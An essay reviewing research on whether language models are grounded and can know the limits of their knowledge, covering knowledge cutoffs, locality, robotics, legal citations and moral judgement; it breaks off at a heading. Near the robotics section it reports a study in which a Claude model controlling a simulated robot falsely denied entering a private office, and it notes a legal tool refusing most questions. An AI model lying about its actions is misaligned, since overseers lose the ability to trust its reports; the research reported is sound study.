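Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether a model's vectors, the long lists of numbers it computes with, are about anything. Researchers use "grounding" for several kinds of link, including those from words to sensory images, other words and database entries. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it represents, can solve Harnad's problem. The other links, including Harnad's own link to the senses, lead to more representations. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but holds that the problem remains unsolved.

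Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models can have this access, using two conditions from philosophical theories of mental content. First, a state must carry information about a thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Second, it must have gained the function of carrying that information through selection or learning. Having this function makes error possible. For example, cells in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so they misrepresent the scene if they fire when no edge is there.

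On this account, a model trained on text meets the first condition indirectly, because people write about things they have dealt with. Similarly, most people can think and talk about enriched uranium without ever having been near it. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to feedback training, in which people rank a model's answers by standards that include truthfulness, and developers adjust the model's weights so that its answers rank higher. Some internal states persist through this process because they help the model say true things.

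Training on human rankings does not guarantee that a model's states represent what is true. Raters reward what they believe, so where they are mistaken or do not check, the training favours states that track their opinions. Even if the states do represent what is true, this does little for certification, because, according to Coelho Mollo and Millière, a system's accuracy is irrelevant to whether it represents. Prey animals often react to predators that are not there, since a false alarm harms them far less than a missed predator. Their alarm still represents a predator, even though it is unreliable evidence that one is present.

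Another argument is that learning about the world helps a model predict text. What people write about journeys, borders and weather depends on where cities are, so a model that stores something like a map can predict many such sentences at once. Training on text should therefore favour storing one. Coelho Mollo and Millière review some of the evidence for this. Liétard and colleagues tried to recover the coordinates of cities, and whether two countries share a border, from the internal states of several models. They did better than chance with every model, and better with larger ones. When Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical codes, it produced good codes for other colours.

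In a 2026 Brains Blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière add the case of models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game. These models can encode the position on the board, and the encoded position affects the moves they predict.

These findings don't establish reference by themselves, because structural matches between two collections of things are easy to find. But they show that "only patterns of words" is a misleading description of what models learn about space, colour and board games. Experiments on other physical concepts and on time test how far these findings extend.

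A model cannot determine from its map alone how well the map matches the world. Liétard and colleagues could measure the match because they had the real coordinates. A map that places Canberra 200 kilometres too far west may contain no sign of the error. The model may detect that two of its claims conflict, for instance if it places Canberra both north and south of Sydney. But consistency among its claims would not show that they are true, because indefinitely many sets of claims are consistent and only some of them match the world.

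### Borrowed grounding

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, accept that some internal states of a model may track features of the world, but deny that this amounts to grounding. They argue that people ground their words by perceiving and handling things, by getting information through reliable channels, and by answering to others for what they say. People record the results in books and web pages, which models learn from. In the paper's view, models benefit from this work but cannot do it themselves.

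They also give a formal account of when a model succeeds. Let h be a person's situation, including what she knows and wants to find out. P_human(h) is the set of claims that an idealised person in that situation could draw from reliable texts. P_AI(h) is the set of claims that people would read out of the model's reply. The reply is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that everything in the reply is also in the human set. Any claim outside that set counts as a hallucination. An Air Canada chatbot failed this test when it invented a refund policy for bereaved passengers, because the airline's documents contained no such policy. A support chatbot from the payments company Klarna also failed when it answered a programming question, even though the answer was correct, because its material covered only customer service.

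As the Klarna case shows, an answer is sound in this sense when the evidence supplied for it supports it. An unsupported claim can be true, and a claim that faithfully repeats an error in the texts is sound. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities.

Looking things up poses a problem for Floridi and colleagues' larger claim that hallucination is inevitable because models lack grounding. Their diagram has an arrow for experience that runs from people to the world, and the model has no such arrow. But the human route to an answer does not use that arrow either. It runs from a question to texts and from texts to claims. Someone who has never been to France avoids placing the Eiffel Tower in Berlin by consulting a text, and a model with a search tool can consult the same one. Floridi and colleagues accept that such a system can approximate their soundness condition, though they deny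 that it grounds anything. If so, an ungrounded system can give sound answers, and the lack of grounding cannot by itself explain why a model hallucinates.

Another of their arguments uses Alfred Tarski's principle that the sentence "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. People can move from the quoted sentence to snow, while a model, they argue, only rearranges quotations. But Tarski's principle gives the sentence's truth conditions, the way the world (or a body of rules) must be for it to be true. It does not tell anyone whether the world is that way. A person can understand exactly what would make "It is raining in Canberra" true and have no idea whether to believe it. A model that fully grasped the truth conditions of all its sentences would still have to check them. (For moral and legal sentences, people also dispute what the truth conditions are.)

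### From "not grounded" to "cannot know its limits"

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue that language models "lack metacognition entirely", meaning that they cannot monitor their own thinking. This is one of seven differences they list between human and machine judgement. They describe text generation as a random walk through a network of words, with learned probabilities for each step. The model draws true and false continuations from the same distribution, so in their view it has no internal way to tell them apart. They also argue that a model, unlike a person, cannot withhold judgement because it must always predict something, and that when it prints "I'm not sure" it is only producing another likely sequence of words.

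The point about prediction is weak, because a model that must always produce a next word can still produce "I don't know". The claim that nothing inside a model separates truth from falsehood also conflicts with experiments. For example, Tan and colleagues' classifiers used the models' activations to detect even self-consistent errors on familiar kinds of question. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that an expression of doubt can be empty, as it largely was in Moon's small models. But the larger models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded to the stated penalty, so the way language models generate text does not by itself make their expressions of doubt empty.

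*What Large Language Models Know* (2024) also claims that even a model's true sentences are true by accident, because its design leaves out reference and any means of validating claims. "Accident" seems the wrong word for a model that gets nearly every capital city right. Its training texts name Canberra as Australia's capital because it is the capital. If Australia had moved its capital decades ago, the texts would be different, and the model's answer probably would be too. *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) gives a better description, that models reliably pass on information other people have already justified but do not possess the justification.

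A person who has never seen Canberra can know that it is Australia's capital and can judge how well she knows it. The name comes to her at once, while she hesitates between two guesses for the capital of Palau. She remembers getting Canberra right in a school quiz, and she knows that people often say Sydney by mistake. She can be more confident in her right answers than in her wrong ones without having visited any of the cities.

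Contact with the world does not guarantee the ability to recognize one's own errors. A witness who saw a green car may remember a blue one. If the false memory is as vivid as a true one and there is no photograph to check it against, the witness cannot tell that it is false.

The argument from "not grounded" to "cannot know its limits" needs two more premises, that errors leave no trace inside the system and that the system gets no corrective feedback from outcomes. Without a trace, the system cannot sort its answers, so it can do no better than give them all the same confidence. If errors do leave a trace but the system gets no feedback, it may be unable to learn what the trace means, as with the inverted confidence of Mason and Anand's models.

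A person would be equally unable to know her limits if both premises held for her. Grounding matters to the argument mainly because people so often learn through perception whether their beliefs are true. For example, someone who thinks the kettle is cold will find out by touching it.

Neither premise always holds for language models. Errors sometimes leave a trace, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday. Pretraining also provides an outcome at every step by comparing the model's prediction with the token that actually comes next, but that token is only what somebody wrote. Suppose that 90% of a model's claims on some subject agree with its training texts, and that 80% of those claims are true. If all the claims that disagree with the texts are false, then 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of the model's claims are true. A model that had learned from the texts to be 90% confident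 would be overconfident by 18 percentage points, and more training on the same texts would not correct this.

Scientists first think of a hypothesis and then test it. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025) argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models do only the first part and "lack an external feedback loop" for the second unless developers add other systems. This fairly describes a model working alone after training, but it leaves open how much the model learned about its own errors from feedback during training.

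### What feedback, images and tools change

Feedback training provides some of the correction that pretraining lacks, because a human rater or an automatic grader can mark a fluent answer wrong. The model may remain usefully cautious after the corrections stop, but training has not given it a new way to check later claims.

Philosophers disagree less about images than about text. Floridi and colleagues treat a photograph as one more representation that people made, and say much the same about the sensor data a robot processes. Coelho Mollo and Millière think text alone can be enough for grounding, but they also deny that images or a body would guarantee it. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do. A network trained to predict these recordings would connect words with sights and movements in great detail, but it would still be learning from people's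 contact with the world rather than its own.

This dispute hardly matters for checking whether a sentence is true. A radiologist also works from a digital image, and can use it to tell whether a bone is broken because the image would look different if the bone were whole. A live camera gives a model the same kind of evidence about what is in the next room, but old photographs in its training data do not, however many there are.

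Floridi and colleagues classify search results, databases and the output of computer code as further content for the model to process. This is accurate but overlooks the difference between content absorbed in training and content that depends on how things are today. A search can find a study published after training ended. It can also return falsehoods. If a web page repeats a mistake from the training text, the model's answer can have support and still be wrong.

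Developers have begun to include action in training as well. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, whose training combines camera images, language and the robot's own movements. If such a robot judges that a cup is within reach and closes its hand on nothing, its sensors can register the error at once, but they provide no such check on its statements about Peano.

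Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether the model alone or the whole system does the representing when a language model works with search, memory and other programs. The same question arises for a certificate. If a search tool did the checking, the certificate covers the model together with the tool, and it lapses when someone disconnects the tool or its index goes out of date.

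## How does lack of contact with the physical world affect a model's view of what it knows?

A model's weights do not change when facts about the world do. Suppose a model's training text ends in April 2024, when Rishi Sunak was prime minister of the United Kingdom. Keir Starmer replaced him on 5 July 2024. A year after the training text ends, a user asks who the prime minister is without mentioning the date. Thousands of pages in the training text name Sunak, so the model answers "Rishi Sunak" with, say, 99% confidence. It would have given the same answer with the same confidence on 4 July 2024, when the answer was still correct.

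Repeated sampling would miss an outdated answer, as it misses other errors that a model repeats consistently. Unlike a made-up birthday, though, an outdated answer was true when the model learned it. The better the model learned the fact, the more confident it will be in that answer after the fact has changed.

A model could in principle allow for change. Suppose prime ministers last four years on average and are as likely to leave in one month as in any other. The chance that the same person is still in office t years after the training text ends is then e^(−t/4), so the model's confidence should be

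0.99 × e^(−t/4),

which is 77% after one year and 60% after two. (A model that knew British politics could do better, because an election was due by January 2025 and Sunak's party was far behind in the polls.) Text can teach a model how long prime ministers usually last. But t is the time between the end of the model's knowledge and today. Today's date is not in the weights, and models are often wrong about when their knowledge ends. Answering as if no time had passed amounts to setting t to zero.

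### Where a model's knowledge ends

Developers usually publish a knowledge cutoff for each model, but it is only a rough guide. Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) found in *Dated Data* that a model's knowledge of a particular resource can stop at a very different date from the published cutoff. They imagine someone taking tax advice from a model with an advertised cutoff of 2023, unaware that its knowledge of the tax code stops in 2022. One reason for the mismatch is that new collections of web pages contain many old pages. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) warn in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that the real cutoff can also be up to a few months later than the stated one.

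Models are often worse than their developers at identifying when their knowledge ends. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for dates after which scores suddenly dropped. They also asked each model for its knowledge cutoff.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Cutoff the model gave | Measured drops in knowledge |
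|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February and September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024 and January 2025 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

The training cutoff dates that models gave for themselves were more often too early than too late. A likely reason is that people wrote most of the training text before the model existed, so the text describes earlier models. GPT-OSS-120B, for example, gave September 2021, which is the published cutoff of GPT-3.5, the model that powered the original ChatGPT. People also keep writing about events for years, so the training data contains relatively little text about the last months before the cutoff.

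Some models were better at declining individual questions than at stating their knowledge cutoff. Grok-4 gave a cutoff in 2023 but answered questions about 2024 well, and its refusals rose from 6.5% to 77% around the point where its knowledge ended. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 95% of questions about events after December 2024, while the small Gemma 3 4B declined only 13% after its own knowledge dropped off. But these questions were about new events, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. A model may decline them because it has no answer stored, whereas it has an outdated answer to the question about the prime minister.

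Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, tested whether models can tell which facts tied to specific dates they know. They collected 2,226 American facts from 1999 to 2026, including economic statistics, share prices and the central bank's interest-rate decisions. In one version of each question, the model chose from three or four possible answers. In another, each answer appeared twice, once with a claim to know it and once as a guess. They measured accuracy on 1,340 of the facts, excluding figures that a model could get right by repeating the previous month's value. Random guessing would have been right about 27% of the time.

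GPT-5 got 76% of the 1,340 facts used to measure accuracy right but claimed to know only about 45% of them (38% of the full set of 2,226). It was right on 95% of the facts it claimed to know and on 61% of those it said it did not know. Some of these denials are reasonable. GPT-5 picked Intel's closing price for January 2021, $55.51, from four options while calling it a guess, and a person who found one of the prices vaguely familiar might do the same. The gap was widest for share prices, where GPT-5 got 59% right and claimed to know 5%.

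Llama-3.3-70B had the opposite problem. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge for another seven quarters, until early 2023. On Pęzik and colleagues' news questions, the same model's last drop in performance came in September 2023. Its knowledge of news therefore seems to extend about two years beyond its knowledge of prices and statistics, so a single cutoff date would not be right for both.

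### Here, now and this object

Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B, indirectly, whether factory workers with a blood lead level of 15 µg/dL needed intervention. The model used higher American thresholds without expressing uncertainty, although the European Union had adopted 15 as its limit in February 2024. Pęzik and colleagues treat this as a case of outdated knowledge. But an EU limit does not apply to an American factory, so the correct answer also depended on where the workers were.

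Philosophers call words such as "here", "now" and "this" indexicals. Each follows a rule that a model can learn from text. "Now", for example, usually refers to the time at which someone says it. But to apply the rule, the model needs to know what time that is. The same weights may serve users in Oslo and Canberra at the same moment. If both type "What time is it here?" and the model receives nothing else, no single time is right for both cities. Mason and Anand's argument about two possible worlds applies, except that both worlds are real.

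If someone points at a mushroom and asks whether this one is safe to eat, a model that has memorised every field guide still has no information about that mushroom. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* gives the example of a robot cooking dinner, which needs information about its particular situation, such as whether this kitchen has a rice cooker on a high shelf and whether tonight's guest can't have gluten or dairy.

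Limits of this kind can be easy to state. "I can't tell what time it is where you are" is true of any model that has only its weights and the question, so a model can learn to say it without assessing its own memory. These limits are harder to state when the question's dependence on time or place is implicit. The answer to "Who is the prime minister?" depends on the current date, but only the present tense shows this. The question about lead levels depended on a place that nobody had mentioned.

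Developers can put the date and the user's location in the prompt, but a model cannot check them without other evidence. Qian and colleagues told models to assume a past date, such as 31 May 2023, and to predict a figure for the following month. The share of answers in which GPT-5 claimed to already know the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy fell only from 76% to 75%. The prompt told GPT-5 to answer as it would have on that date, so it dropped the claims partly because it was following instructions. Still, anyone using those answers to test GPT-5's forecasting would have mistaken remembered facts for predictions.

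### Facts that mostly local people write about

Other facts are public, but few people outside one region write about them. Kale (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on such facts. Each model estimated its chance of answering a question correctly before trying it and again after seeing its own answer. Kale calls this "temporal" confidence, but the study did not test facts that change. The questions included 750 pieces of English trivia, the same trivia translated into Marathi (a language of western India), and 201 questions that Marathi speakers wrote from local news published before the models' cutoffs. One of the local questions was where in the city of Nashik a tribunal had halted tree felling in 2022.

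The table gives the expected calibration error.

| Questions | GPT-5.4, before | GPT-5.4, after | Claude Sonnet 4.6, before | Claude Sonnet 4.6, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English trivia | 0.195 | 0.194 | 0.071 | 0.077 |
| Same trivia in Marathi | 0.205 | 0.189 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Local news in Marathi | 0.421 | 0.287 | 0.378 | 0.255 |

Changing the language made little difference for GPT-5.4 and a moderate one for Claude, but calibration was much worse for both on the local questions. On those, GPT-5.4's confidence before answering had an AUC of 0.52 and Claude's had 0.56, both close to chance. But GPT-5.4's AUC was only 0.57 on the English trivia, so its confidence did little to separate right answers from wrong ones even there. Kale also cautions that locality alone may not explain the gap, because the local questions differed from the translated ones in other ways. For example, people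 graded the local answers by hand and could give partial credit.

The study also included 500 mathematics questions and 400 logic puzzles. Claude's AUC in mathematics rose from 0.50 before the attempt to 0.79 after it, but only from 0.66 to 0.70 on the English trivia. Working through a problem can reveal whether the method is sound, while producing a name adds little evidence about whether the name is right. On the logic puzzles, however, Claude's calibration error rose from 0.34 to 0.47 after it saw the answer.

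Two annotators then sorted 200 wrong answers by type. The model's average confidence was highest for made-up facts, at 84% before answering and 76% after. This is partly because the annotators defined this category as facts that the model had invented confidently. Even so, looking at such an answer again did not lower the model's confidence by much.

### What text teaches about the physical world

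Text teaches models about times as well as places. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark used simple probes on Llama 2 models to estimate the coordinates of places, as Liétard and colleagues had tried to do, and the dates of events such as the deaths of historical figures. But these maps and timelines do not show where or when the model itself is. More recent work shows the effects of this gap. Some of the models that Pęzik and colleagues tested were wrong by years about their own cutoffs, and language models controlling robots in 2026 still had trouble tracking the robot's location.

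Text seems to teach models less about sensing and handling things than about matters such as emotion. *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared ratings of about 4,400 words by people and by models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. Some ratings concerned matters such as emotion, while others concerned the senses or the parts of the body that people use to act on a thing. The models agreed with people most on ratings unrelated to the senses or movement, less on those about the senses, and least on those about movement. Models trained on images as well as text came closer to people on ratings related to vision.

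These ratings measure how people experience things rather than physical facts. A model could misjudge how strongly people associate a pedal with the foot and still know how a bicycle works. The experiment also compared ratings without measuring the models' confidence, so it doesn't show whether they could have recognised where they had learned less from text.

### What a robot can learn by trying

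A robot can test whether an action works by attempting it. In 2022, a large team at Google and its sister company Everyday Robots used this to correct a language model's plans, in a system called SayCan (Ahn and colleagues, *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*). A language model can suggest a sensible way to clean up a spilled drink, but doesn't know what this robot can do in this kitchen. SayCan therefore gave each of the robot's possible next steps a score:

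score = (probability the language model gives the step) × (estimated chance that the step will succeed from here)

SayCan estimated the robot's chance of success at each step using separate functions, many of which the researchers had trained on the results of the robot's earlier attempts. Suppose there is no sponge in view, and the language model gives "pick up the sponge" 60% and "find a sponge" 30%. If the chances of success are 5% and 90%, multiplying gives scores of 0.03 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge first. On 101 instructions, SayCan chose a suitable sequence of steps 84% of the time and carried it out successfully 74% of the time.

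SayCan made its estimate before each step and could not easily react if the step then failed. *Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) told the language model whether each step had worked. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) found that older and newer models did about equally well on their first tries at some simple control tasks, such as balancing a pendulum. The newer models mostly pulled ahead on later tries, after seeing what had happened. In another task, the model ordered a robot to turn and had to notice from the next camera image that the robot had not turned far enough. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher on this task than Opus 4.6.

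Removing feedback makes a robot less reliable and less efficient. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*, a Chinese news report, describes simulated tests in which researchers stopped telling the controlling model how far its movements had missed. Success at following instructions fell from 90% to 80%, and the average number of planning decisions rose from 16.7 to 35.6.

*Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis in November 2026, reported how well general-purpose language models could control a simulated humanoid. Each model was given ten tasks, including moving a box to a shelf, playing a melody on a toy piano and loading a dishwasher. It had five practice attempts at each task and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.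 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 with 43. Astra succeeded in every attempt at playing the piano, using the abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. Across all the models, only five dishes were placed in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

Success in this test depended on the state of the scene. Pouring coffee, for example, required at least 150 ml of water to pass through the filter with no more than 5% spilled. The 61 successes therefore measure what Astra could do, but not whether it could distinguish them from its 39 failures. Testing that would require recording whether the model classified each attempt as a success and comparing its answer with the simulator's result. Google calls this ability success detection, and its *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* lists it as a separate strength of a model built for reasoning about robots, alongside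 skills such as reading instruments.

Even a model that knows what its robot has done may report it falsely. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but often misread their surroundings when controlling the robot. In one situation, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100 runs, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed these situations to bring out failures, so the figure does not estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use.

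## Can a model know the limits of its knowledge about morals, law and social rules?

Claude Fable 5.1 denied that its simulated robot had entered a private office. The simulator's log could show where the robot had been, but not whether the denial was morally wrong or whether the robot was allowed in, which depended on a rule made by the people running the building.

The rule about the office is what the philosopher John Searle called an institutional fact, one that depends on human institutions. So are the facts that a piece of paper is money, that two people are married and that a statute is in force. An authority can usually settle such facts, as when a registrar confirms a marriage or a court rules on a statute. But no authority that everyone accepts can settle whether a lie was wrong, even if nearly everybody agrees about that particular lie.

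A certificate for an institutional claim must therefore be correct about both what the authority decided and whether that decision covers the case. For a moral claim, people also disagree about what the certificate would have to match to be correct.

### What a legal certificate has to cover

The official text of a statute is the wording that the legislature enacted, not just evidence of it, so a model with that text in its prompt can check the wording directly. It is harder to check whether the statute governs someone's case. Even if its wording never changes, a statute applies only in certain places, takes effect on one date and may lapse on another, and a court can later strike it down or interpret it narrowly.

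Taranukhin and Shwartz (2026), in *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant*, list five conditions for relying on a legal claim. The authority behind it must exist, support the claim, apply to the case, be current on the relevant date and have the legal status that the answer gives it. (A dissenting judge's opinion is a real source, but it does not bind anyone.)

In their main example, someone has lost an American federal case against the Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model that answers yes can cite a real rule on the right subject, Rule 4(a)(1)(A) of the Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure. That answer would be right if the opponent were a private company, but the next paragraph of the rule allows 60 days when a federal agency is a party. A reader who trusted the answer might give up on day 31, when they still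 had about a month to appeal.

If the user doesn't mention who the opponent was, the question fits both situations. Floridi and colleagues consider a reply to an ambiguous question safe only if it holds under every reading. A safe reply here would be "30 days, or 60 if the federal government is a party" rather than "You have 30 days." Taranukhin and Shwartz want evaluations to give credit for narrowing an answer in this way and to mark down a blanket refusal, because it withholds information that the law supports.

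Some legal questions have no settled answer until a court gives one. *Examining epistemological challenges of large language models in law* (Paseri and Durante, 2025) describes a view on which "this section is valid Illinois law" implies that Illinois courts will behave in a certain way under given conditions. On this view, a model's 80% confidence is a forecast that anyone could score after the courts had ruled. But a judge who asks what the law requires does not want a forecast of her own ruling. H. L. A. Hart also pointed out that a court's decision can be final without being infallible, so a model that predicted a court's decisions perfectly would also predict its mistakes about the law.

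### Invented and misapplied authorities

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York court sanctioned lawyers who had cited non-existent cases from ChatGPT. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that by October 2026 one public database listed 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. In 933 of the matters, someone had cited a real authority for a claim it does not support. The database counts only errors that were discovered, so its growth may partly reflect heavier use of AI and more suspicious judges.

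The best-known evaluation of legal research tools, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), is now mostly out of date. It tested three commercial products on 202 questions in spring 2024. Each product searched a legal collection before answering, and one vendor had advertised "hallucination-free" citations. The products made false statements, or cited sources that did not support their claims, on 17% to 33% of the questions. GPT-4, which had no database to search, did worse.

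Lexis+ AI, for instance, presented the "undue burden" test for abortion restrictions as current law, although the Supreme Court had abandoned it in 2022. The case it cited was real and no court had overturned it, but the answer relied on that case's description of an older decision that the Court had overruled. Another product, Ask Practical Law AI, refused or gave no sources on 62% of the questions. It answered only 19% accurately and about as many wrongly, so its apparent caution did little to screen out errors.

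Newer models do not always make fewer citation errors. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave the same 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of ChatGPT models. About 25% of the citations from early GPT-3.5 models were to cases that did not exist or had a different name. The rate fell to 1.23% with a mid-2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. The rise does not seem to come from citing more obscure cases, because the GPT-4o models cited the most obscure ones.

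These rates leave out real cases that a model misdescribed. *Citation Grounding Measures the Oracle* (2026) lists two other errors that can involve real sources: citing a repealed version of a provision and applying a rule from the wrong legal system. It concludes that checking whether citations exist can catch fabrications but cannot give a hallucination rate.

In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) checked, claim by claim, the answers of eight systems that searched either the European Union's data protection regulation or a national civil code in French. One of the systems built on GPT-5 had the best overall record, but 20% of its answers on the regulation and 8% on the civil code contained at least one claim that the evidence did not support. For the worst systems, the figure was nearly half. The 8% is doubtful because they also report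 that 17% of the same answers contained a claim that the evidence contradicted, and by their definitions all of those answers should be included in the 8%.

Demir tested more directly whether models can tell that the right authority is missing, using CaseHOLD, a collection of passages from American court opinions. Each passage cites a case but leaves out its holding (the point the case decided), and the model has to pick the holding from five options. Demir added a sixth option, "none of these", and made it the correct answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the right holding with a similar one from another case.

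Six generative models still picked a holding in 38% to 86% of those items. In a pilot, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna also gave confidence ratings, which averaged 91% for its wrong picks. Demir tested mostly small, cheap models at low reasoning settings, so stronger models at higher settings may do better.

The study also included four "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a holding in 30% of the items that had no correct one, but it also answered "none" in 26% of the items that did. The probability that the four models gave to "none" separated the two kinds of item with an AUC of 0.73 to 0.89, so it was a useful signal of when the correct holding was missing.

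### What could 80% confidence in a moral claim match?

Demir could calculate these figures because the courts' own opinions supplied the answers. A model that gives 80% to the claim that eating meat is wrong has a Brier score of (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the claim is true and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it is false. Choosing between these scores requires an answer key, and the main theories of what morality is differ on what that key would be.

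Moral realists think that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks about them. On this view, the 80% is an ordinary probability that the claim is true, but nobody has a list of the true moral claims to check it against. Researchers could test a model on claims that almost everyone accepts, such as that torturing people for fun is wrong. However, a good score on these would be weak evidence of how well the model does on the contested questions people want help with, such as whether eating meat is wrong, just as a good score on easy trivia is weak evidence about hard trivia.

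Constructivists hold that moral truths are whatever a suitable procedure would produce. John Rawls, for example, asked which principles of justice people would choose if they did not know their own place in society. On this view, a model that is 80% confident that eating meat is wrong is 80% confident that the right procedure would condemn it. Real people cannot forget who they are, so an actual debate can only approximate Rawls's procedure. Constructivists also disagree about which procedure to use, and a model could be well calibrated for one and badly calibrated for another.

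Relativists hold that moral claims are true or false only relative to the standards of a group. A model could reasonably give 99% to "eating meat is wrong by the standards of Jainism" and 1% to the same claim about Argentine cattle ranchers. Researchers can study both groups, so relativism comes closest to providing a usable answer key. But the certificate has to name the group, much as an answer about safe lead levels has to name the country. Surveying a group may not be enough to establish what is wrong by its standards, because members can misapply them.

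Expressivists think that calling something wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, and does not describe a fact. On the simplest version of this view, the 80% is not a probability of anything. It can't be the strength of the disapproval either, because someone can be certain that a small lie was slightly wrong and unsure whether eating meat is a grave wrong. Michael Smith made an objection of this kind in 2002. Simon Blackburn, an expressivist who wants to keep ordinary talk of moral error, suggests that people who admit they might be wrong are admitting that an improved outlook might change their minds. The 80% could then be the estimated probability that an attitude would survive such improvement. Nobody knows how to score that estimate, and it is unclear whether language models have attitudes.

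### Verdicts that change with the wording

It is easier to test whether a model's verdict stays the same after a change that should make no difference. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)". It also found that the way earlier studies presented the options had distorted their results, and concluded that those studies' findings about models' moral judgements do not hold.

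Haas and colleagues discussed the same weakness in *Nature* in 2026. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news site at co-author Joshua May's university, they describe models that chose one answer to a question in multiple choice and gave the opposite answer to the same question in a short reply of their own.

Under all four theories, the label on an option has no bearing on whether an act is wrong. Researchers can therefore check whether a model's verdict changes when they reword the question or relabel the options, without knowing the right answer. A verdict that changes deserves little reliance. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that the verdict is right, because the test, like repeated sampling, detects indecision, and a model that defended slavery in every format would pass.

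Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the considerations that matter morally. Certifying a model on a whole kind of moral question would require evidence of competence, since a model may do well on familiar cases by drawing on published discussions of them. They therefore propose testing models on unfamiliar cases, including one in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother, and changing the details of cases to see whether the model responds to the right ones. For example, deceiving a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine before a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference.

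Such tests require agreement about which details matter. Everyone can agree that the day of the week doesn't matter, but whether an animal's intelligence matters is part of the dispute over the ethics of eating it, so in that case the original problem remains. May doubts that current models have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

Other evidence is mixed. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, in *Discerning What Matters*, compared six models with lay people and professional philosophers. One skill they examined was noticing that a scenario left out necessary information, which is close to knowing the limits of one's own judgement. The models generally beat the lay people on standard short scenarios, but several did worse than the lay people when the researchers mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined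 results from a test that grades moral reasoning against written rubrics. They concluded that models reason about morals significantly better than researchers had believed, partly because most moral problems involve a vast number of considerations.

### Predicting what people would say

Moral questions have no answer key, so studies of moral judgement usually use people's answers instead. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that most evaluations mainly test whether a model's verdicts match human ones. They object that reasonable people can disagree about the supposedly correct verdict.

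Matching human verdicts is still a real skill. If a model gives 80% to the claim that most Norwegian adults would call some act wrong, a survey can settle the matter. After enough such claims, researchers can measure the model's calibration as they would a weather forecaster's. (Predicting that 80% of Norwegians would call the act wrong is a different forecast, but a survey can score that too.)

A model can predict public opinion correctly even when that opinion is wrong. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between Black and white people in 1958, and 94% in 2021. Suppose a model had predicted both figures exactly. Someone who treated the majority view as the moral answer would have concluded from its predictions that these marriages were wrong in 1958 and fine in 2021. Both conclusions are correct only under a very simple relativism, in which an act is right if most people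 in the country approve of it.

A model can also report that people are divided on a question, and readers can check this against surveys. The report is useful, but the level of disagreement does not show where moral knowledge ends. Americans were far from evenly divided in 1958, yet few people today would say the question was settled then.

### People have no moral instrument either

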